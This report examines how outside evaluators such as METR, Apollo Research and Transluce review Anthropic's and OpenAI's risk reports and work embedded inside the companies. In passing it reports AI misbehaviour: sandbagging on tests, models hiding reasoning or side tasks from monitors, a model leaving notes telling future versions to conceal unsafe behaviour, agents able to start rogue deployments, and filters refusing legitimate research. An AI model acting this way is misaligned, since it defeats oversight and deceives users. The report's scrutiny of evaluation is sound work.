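METR then sent Anthropic its assurance checklist, part of which covered the quality of METR's access. Anthropic also had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, whether any checkpoint had deliberately done badly on a test, and whether it was withholding anything else that a researcher would consider essential.

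METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers to the checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked whether anybody had used the company's whistleblowing procedures to complain about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. METR has published the checklist's questions but can't publish the answers.

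The most useful exchange concerned the model's chain of thought. If a company penalises a model during training for writing about bad behaviour there, the model may learn to stop writing about it without learning to behave better. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

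This is good evidence that questions from outside can correct an honest mistake. METR had a weaker check against deliberate falsehoods. It got permission to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, and the company put out an open call for volunteers. METR could also approach other employees privately. By the time it finished the review, it had interviewed one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from the company's.

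METR couldn't directly verify some of the answers. For example, Anthropic gave it estimates of how much *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had gone into different models. These estimates helped to show that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

The review of the Opus 4.6 report in early 2026 relied more heavily on written questions. METR asked more than two dozen and dropped or softened some of its objections because of the replies. In one reply, Anthropic revealed that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

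### Judging redactions

Readers of the public version can see that a passage is missing but can't judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it. METR can, because it has read the original. It applies four criteria:

- the nature and extent of the redactions
- whether it agrees with the company's public reasons for them
- whether they strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency
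- whether they affect any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

In the 2025 report, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. Most of them covered technical details, such as how the company filters training data. METR found the redactions reasonable, but asked for a public summary of the redacted evidence about differences between models. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of effective compute, but not the estimate itself.

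The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, but METR noted that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would also have cited the company's operational security. METR accepted all five on balance, but thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside.

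These criteria apply only to passages that a company writes and then removes. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic's report should have included facts that the company had revealed only in private correspondence. A company could therefore avoid criticism of its redactions by leaving sensitive facts out of the report from the start.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review shows how much an evaluator can learn from the evidence behind a summary. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet automate research and development. The company reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the surrounding tools.

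The model's system card had already disclosed that five of the 16 first answered differently. Three thought it likely that the model could meet this standard, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier standard or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic supplied the questionnaire and details of these follow-ups for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest estimate an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the standard even if all 16 employees believed there was a 40% chance that it did. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which might have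 influenced their answers. One of the five employees had never directly changed their answer, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. METR based its own conclusion on its tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from use could not have existed before release. The review is a strong criticism of Anthropic's argument, but it came too late to influence the decision to sell the model.

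### Five verdicts

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in the autumn of 2026, on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

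Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The table compares the terms of all five reviews.

| Published | Subject | Non-public evidence | Anthropic's control over the review | METR's verdict |
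|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report; internal review; checklist and other answers; one structured interview | Review before publication; no changes made | Risk is low |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report; internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one minor point | Risk is very low but not negligible; some claims are weak |
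| 8 May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Supplement on the survey and internal monitoring; material from the March review | Veto and redaction; neither used | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish it |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment | Internal report only | Veto and redaction; neither used | Risk is low, but the methods are open to question |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research by models as of 15 July | Private report; extensive other data | Redaction | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

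The first three reviews took four to ten weeks from start to publication, compared with the week that some testers get. The longer period left time for several rounds of correction. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review had six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The final version had three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Since March 2026, METR has sometimes published its original review alongside the updated one, so readers can see what the company changed in response.

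The November assessment also shows that deeper access for a reviewer can leave readers with findings they cannot fully check. METR published a separate analysis of the speed of Anthropic's research, using data that included test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, but readers have to trust METR about what that information showed.

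Anthropic isn't firmly committed to such reviews. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety framework promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public ones. The table of contents of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also lists a review by Claude, the company's own model, which can hardly count as independent.

### Chemical and biological weapons

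METR didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and says it lacks expertise in those fields. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, among the company's evaluators.

SecureBio works under tighter terms than METR now does. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, places SecureBio in the lowest of three tiers of outside assessment. Evaluators in this tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without the company's approval. A detailed account of what a model can do in biology might help somebody build a weapon, which would justify letting Anthropic remove dangerous details but not letting it suppress an unfavourable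 conclusion.

### Four companies in one report

A review of one company's risk report starts from that company's argument. In early 2026 METR instead asked four companies for evidence and wrote the assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It concerns the AI agents that companies use internally, so METR didn't tie it to any model's release.

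Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its technology was improving. METR also ran its own tests and used public sources.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't make the deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it.

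The companies had less control over the text than in most of METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR wrote a private report for each company, which decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

The companies kept other kinds of influence. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing that it had taken part. A company could also redact or anonymise facts about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant,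 and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions and is unusually frank about these compromises, which it attributes partly to its need for good relations with the companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the companies they evaluate. But an evaluator with no financial tie to a company can still need its goodwill to get access again.

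### If a developer wanted to mislead its reviewer

METR says its four-company pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The same is true of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, partly because of the publication terms but more basically because much of the private evidence consisted of the company's own statements and summaries. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have given false answers to the checklist, and one interview would probably not have exposed them.

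More interviews would help, as long as the evaluator chose the interviewees. Suppose one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would say so. Interviewing one randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of revealing the false answer, and interviewing 20 has an 88% chance. Employees who volunteer at the company's request may be less likely to know that the answer is false or to say so.

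Evaluators also need to see original records. They can more easily trust an estimate of effective compute if they can compare it with the training logs, and survey results if they can read every answer. METR wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Such standards could require a company to announce its participation at the start, so that it couldn't withdraw without the public knowing, and could limit its control over the text to specific kinds of redaction.

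A false answer should also have consequences. The European Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information, but METR cannot. METR's main sanction is a critical review, and Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of three of METR's five reviews of its reports.

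## Evaluators who work inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works temporarily on a developer's premises or in its internal systems. She can look for evidence that the company hasn't thought to give her, including while a model is still in training. Apollo Research argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol developed a similar problem during training, when it began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who could read the training records might notice such notes even if tests of the finished model missed them.

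Embedded evaluators went from proposal to contract in about two months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI published its own principles by 22 September, Apollo Research did so on 30 September, and METR proposed terms on 14 October. Anthropic announced the next day that it had let METR into the company, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

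Both companies did this voluntarily, so their contracts decide what an evaluator sees, whom she talks to and what she may publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, by two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, shows how little a short visit can cover. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three investigators had spent eight hours a day on site just reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

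They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, while acknowledging that the agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing together. More time would have let the team check more of the agents' work, but it wouldn't have solved that problem.

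The way OpenAI divided the time probably did some harm too. Investigators who have two days, and don't know whether they will get more, have to choose questions they can answer in that time. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, doubts that the study was complete. The investigators' own description of their methods supports that criticism.

METR and Redwood Research tried a different arrangement at OpenAI the same summer, with deep access but little freedom to publish. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept its devices on the premises.

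OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators also hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. A contract should probably give evaluators a return visit to check such fixes, since readers will care more about whether a fault still exists than whether it existed in July.

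### What the evaluator examines

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluations start from the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will test four claims about *subversion*, which means a model covertly working against its developer's controls:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert them.
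- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

When a claim is specific, evaluators know what evidence to ask for. Readers also get a clear result, at least if the claim is false, because one attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use. Showing that no attempt took place is much harder. According to UA.News, OpenAI will limit Apollo Research's access to agreed claims, models and periods, so the evaluators can't rule out an attempt by another model or in another month. Their report will need to state these limits along with the claim.

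A company is also unlikely to volunteer a claim for testing if it expects the claim to fail. METR's assessment at OpenAI partly avoids this problem because it covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far instead of a list of claims. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR would set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

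The letter's signatories want evaluators to examine much more, including serious incidents and how the company trains, deploys and oversees its systems. No small team could cover all this in a few weeks. The signatories therefore ask each company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. For a company with one product, such as the example developer, a cheaper compromise might be a single team that spends four days a week on agreed claims and the fifth on anything it finds suspicious.

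### Whom the company lets in

A company that opens its code to outsiders has good reason to check who they are. In its pilot with Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But a company could reject a known critic and claim that she is a security risk. A contract could discourage this by requiring the company to give written reasons and letting the evaluator publish how many people it turned away.

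Companies also choose which organisation evaluates them, and that choice probably matters more than the choice of staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, says experts see this as a threat to independence. METR, for example, admits that it needs good relations with the companies.

#### Payment

The signatories would allow some payment to evaluators by developers, but they want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on the findings, to have no other significant commercial business with the company, and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also want reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

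Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. That removes the most obvious financial pressure, but few organisations can afford to lend staff to a rich company for free.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A direct fee is compatible with the letter if it doesn't depend on the findings. But Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. That looks like the kind of commercial tie the signatories want to exclude, because an Accenture team that found a serious fault in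 Claude would be criticising a product in which its firm has a business interest.

Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is doubtful for other reasons. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it may be useful, but it doesn't count as an outside check.

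#### Later employment

Companies worry that evaluators will learn their methods and take them to a rival, Reuters reported in October. The public faces a different risk, that an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it. A *cooling-off period*, during which an evaluator cannot take certain jobs, reduces both risks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest in the protocols for its pilots.

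A ban as long as two years might deter the best candidates, since few people can do this work and many of them could earn more at a developer. The example developer could ask evaluators not to train models for a competitor for six months after they leave, and promise not to hire them itself for a year. The limit on its own hiring is longer because a promised job could influence the report, while technical secrets lose some of their value in a few months.

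A ban on later jobs doesn't cover an evaluator that works for two rivals at once, and METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using a separate team for each company would reduce the risk of a leak, but would also make it harder for METR to notice the same fault at both.

### Systems and documents

The signatories ask that evaluators get access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. This is more precise than "employee-like access", since different employees have different levels of access. It also means the company and the evaluators don't have to list every database in advance.

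Anthropic accepted something close to this for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. However, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these as subjects Anthropic can redact from METR's reports, and mentions only "certain" details of the architecture. The difference matters because METR can still take account of information it has seen but can't publish.

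The architecture may affect risk as well as profits. For example, a design change that made a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down could be a valuable trade secret, but it would also make the chain of thought less useful for catching misbehaviour. One of Reuters' sources described this overlap between intellectual property and evidence of risk as a main sticking point in negotiations.

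OpenAI instead decides access project by project. Transluce will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. It can also read selected tests of *alignment* (how far a model behaves as its developer intends), many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce can run some of its own tests too. It has to ask for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

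This approach exposes fewer secrets and lets OpenAI match the access to the question. But an evaluator has to know that a document exists before she can ask for it. An employee browsing the company's internal messages might come across a complaint about a faulty monitor that appears in no official file. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar objection in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), pointing out that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack messages.

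Transluce will at least report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so OpenAI will have to consider how readers would judge a refusal.

METR proposed in October that evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally also have the company's training code and simulation tools. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first assessment with METR would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

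### Conversations with staff

Staff can tell an evaluator which documents are out of date, which test everybody distrusts and whom to ask next. The signatories therefore want candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees, and METR's proposal calls for private interviews. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

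At OpenAI, Apollo Research may speak only to employees the company has approved, though it can suggest names. If another employee approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a problem discreetly would presumably not want the company involved. California's whistleblower rules may not protect the engineer, since they don't cover reports to outside evaluators.

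OpenAI also bars Apollo Research from publishing information from these conversations unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal *attestation* or the evaluators can establish it independently. A reasonable argument for this rule is that employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a casual remark over lunch shouldn't become a published finding about the company.

Suppose an engineer at the example developer tells an evaluator that the company switched off a monitor for ten days in March because it slowed down the agents. He may not know that a second monitor was running. The evaluator can publish his account if the company attests to it or if she finds the gap in the logs herself. But if the company declines and the logs are outside the agreed access, she can say only that the company declined to attest to something and how this limits her conclusions. Readers would learn that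 evidence was missing, but not that the agents may have run unmonitored for ten days.

The restrictions on access and publication therefore make each other worse. A rule that requires independent proof is much less fair to an evaluator who can't search the logs than to one who can. The example developer could solve most of the problem by giving evaluators automatic access to any record that would confirm or refute what an employee told them.

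### What reaches the public

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The terms it announced later that week support this account. Under those terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

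METR's arrangement is the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, though evaluators in the middle tier will also be able to dispute redactions publicly. SecureBio is still in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is understandable for a new partner, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company.

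Redaction clauses can vary widely in breadth. The signatories would allow only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove most of its evidence. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

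Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but the agreement explicitly rules out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is hard to enforce, since the most unfavourable evidence about a new model will often be confidential too. The right to explain how a redaction affects the conclusions may be a more useful protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot.

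#### Models that never go on sale

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose the example developer's public model passes a test for deception, but a stronger internal model that writes the company's code fails it. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could publish only the public model's result. The public might never learn about the failure, because SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that stays in-house.

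OpenAI has a commercial reason for this restriction, since results on an unreleased model could show rivals how far ahead the company is. But a complete ban seems broader than necessary, because an evaluator could often report that an internal model had failed a test for deception without giving the model's name, other scores or release date.

#### Time to fix faults

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly follow the same practice, because describing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers more than customers. The main danger is indefinite delay. To prevent this, a contract could give the company 30 days to fix a fault, then let the evaluator publish at least its nature and severity, and the technical details once it is fixed.

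A deadline suits faults that an engineer can repair. It makes less sense when an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring is poor throughout, because improving it could take a year. In that case, the evaluator should be able to publish the conclusion at once.

#### Disputes

Transluce has an unusually clear route for raising disagreements with OpenAI about access, redactions and other terms. It first goes to its contact at the company, and can then escalate to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the normal route fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models.

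This gives people with authority over the company information that its managers might have preferred to soften. The signatories ask for the same kind of prompt, unfiltered communication with boards. But the committee belongs to the organisation being examined, and the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant in California's lawsuit, so committee members may be reluctant to publish a finding that the state's lawyers could use. An outside arbitrator with a security clearance could decide disputes about redactions more independently, though the company would have to trust one more person with its secrets.

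Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank inspector represents the state and can stay even if the bank wants her to leave.

### Seven agreements compared

| Agreement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people assess models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
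| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological chapter in the August risk report | Lowest tier, for narrow investigations | Anthropic's approval needed |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Model evaluations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and checks that models behave as intended | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, from early December, on OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and documents | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
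| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on four claims about subversion | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training records; approved staff | Two reports; redactions possible; attestation or independent proof for what staff say |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed only in outline | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Under OpenAI's protocols, which include a period for responsible disclosure |
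| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |

METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI make the best comparison because the evaluator is the same. At Anthropic, METR can look across the company's practices, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run. This difference must come from what each company was willing to offer and what METR was willing to accept, since METR's skills don't explain it.

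OpenAI's pilots nonetheless allow much more time than the Hugging Face inquiry did. If all six people from Apollo Research work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 days on site for the three investigators in the summer. The Apollo team could read far more of the original records themselves and repeat an experiment that went wrong.

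None of the seven agreements clearly meets every condition in the letter. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest, but its limits on model architecture go beyond the letter's exception for third parties' data. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before his organisation announced a pilot on much weaker terms. Transluce disclosed those terms, and an evaluator may reasonably decide that limited access is better than none. But the weaker terms show how little bargaining power evaluators have when a company can pick somebody else.

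A common standard would help them, because an evaluator could then refuse poor terms without looking unusually difficult. The forum's standard, AEF-1, defines minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, and the signatories point to METR's report on four companies as an early use. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves in that report, often without readers knowing, so following AEF-1 evidently doesn't guarantee everything in the letter.

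### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

Altman said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the November pilots fall far short of that access. Von Arx objected to the pilots' narrow scope and said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

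OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurances, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

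The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it got. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it first appears, because the forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had given METR much closer access in October. But no standard binds the whole industry, and Anthropic also acknowledges that the rules on access, reporting and funding aren't settled.

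OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to let these organisations in. Both judgements seem fair. A company can reasonably start with limited access while it works out how to protect its secrets, as long as it doesn't claim that this limited access fulfils its promise.

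OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't finalised the details. Their next agreement will be a good test of whether evaluators really get more access. If OpenAI lets them read internal messages, choose their own interviewees and publish findings about internal models, it will have answered most of the objections to the pilots. If it keeps the same restrictions, it will be hard to blame them on the lack of a standard.

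## Access for academics and independent researchers

Outside evaluators under contract with Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study whether a model could help build a weapon, attack a network or escape its developer's control. Other researchers want to know whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, how a chatbot talks to a lonely 13-year-old, how well it persuades voters, or how it affects wages. Many of them work in small groups at universities and nonprofits, have no contract with a developer, and use the same product as the public.

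A few chosen evaluators couldn't replace independent researchers, because the work needs child psychologists, economists and speakers of many languages. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of faults that outsiders found in released products, including safeguards that fail in less common languages. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, helped to show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", though no company had hired him to look for it.

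### What researchers ask for

Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 AI safety papers into four areas and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. The areas were evaluation, alignment, *robustness* (how well models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs) and *interpretability* (trying to explain models' internal workings). The table shows what each area needs most and where researchers can get it. Entries marked 2023 come from the paper's survey of the interfaces that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold that August.

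| Function | Needed most for | Commercial interfaces | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated prompts | All four areas | Yes, at a price | Yes, on the researcher's own or rented computers |
| Token probabilities | Robustness | 2023: the five likeliest tokens from OpenAI; none from the others | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | Alignment, robustness, some evaluations | OpenAI is closing its service; some Google and Anthropic models, for business customers | Yes |
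| Fine-tuning towards the researcher's own objective | Alignment, robustness | 2023: none | Yes |
| Families of related models | Alignment, evaluation | 2023: several sizes from OpenAI and Anthropic | Where the developer releases several |
| Reading and changing weights and activations | Interpretability | 2023: none | Yes |
| Facts about training and data | Explaining any result | 2023: almost none | Whatever the developer publishes |
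| Versions that stay available | Repeating any study | Until the company retires them | Yes, once downloaded |

Seven of the interviewees, all academics, told Bucknall and Trager that access was a major factor in which projects they took on. Missing information about a model can also lead to errors in published work. One writer assumed that a developer had trained its model on human feedback, used this to explain the model's odd behaviour, and learned after publication that the assumption was wrong.

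The paper's proposed research interface would add five things to a commercial one: facts about the model, token probabilities with control over how the model picks tokens, stable versions, fine-tuning, and model families. It leaves out weights and activations because they are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Trusted researchers would get the most sensitive facts if they agreed to keep them confidential, which might stop them from publishing results that depended on those facts.

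The study contains little about fairness, persuasion or jobs. Its search started from the publications of five AI companies and research groups, and it excluded papers in the social or political sciences. An economist studying which tasks office workers give to a chatbot needs records of how people use it, which the proposed interface wouldn't supply.

Open-weight models provide most of the functions in the table, and 10 of the 18 academic papers in the study relied on them alone. But researchers can't use them to find out how someone else's product responds to its users, since that depends on the product's own model, filters and instructions.

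Commercial access to fine-tuning has recently narrowed. A customer's post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice from OpenAI that existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, according to the software company Tessl, but this may not help a doctoral student with no business account.

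### One study, from the terms of service to the bill

Suppose a university group wants to test whether the example developer's chatbot discourages self-harm as firmly in 20 other languages as it does in English. The researchers would have to write messages like those a distressed teenager might send, and try hard to get a harmful answer.

Researchers who test a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of service with their first prompt. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies' policies in 2024 and found that the terms for most of the leading systems prohibited attempts to get around safeguards, whatever the purpose. A company could respond by closing the account or, in principle, by suing. Besides suing for breach of contract, it could use two American statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium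 Copyright Act on getting around technical locks. OpenAI has argued in court that the *New York Times* hacked its model when the newspaper tested it for a copyright case.

Suspension is the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation, and he had to pay for each new account. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies. Their evidence of the wider effect is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They described people choosing tamer topics to stay out of trouble and sharing their findings only with friends. The sample leaves out anyone the terms had scared off entirely, so it could understate the problem. However, they also report that OpenAI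 often enforced its terms loosely.

Even if nobody suspends the group, a filter may block it. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, predicted that safeguards wouldn't hold outside researchers back much. Several people replied that safeguards already did. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for safety experiments, and another that Anthropic's Fable model had refused to discuss an essay comparing AI training with the human brain. These are anecdotes from people who mostly wanted to use the models as assistants, but a filter that blocks discussion of such an essay would probably also block a script full of suicidal messages.

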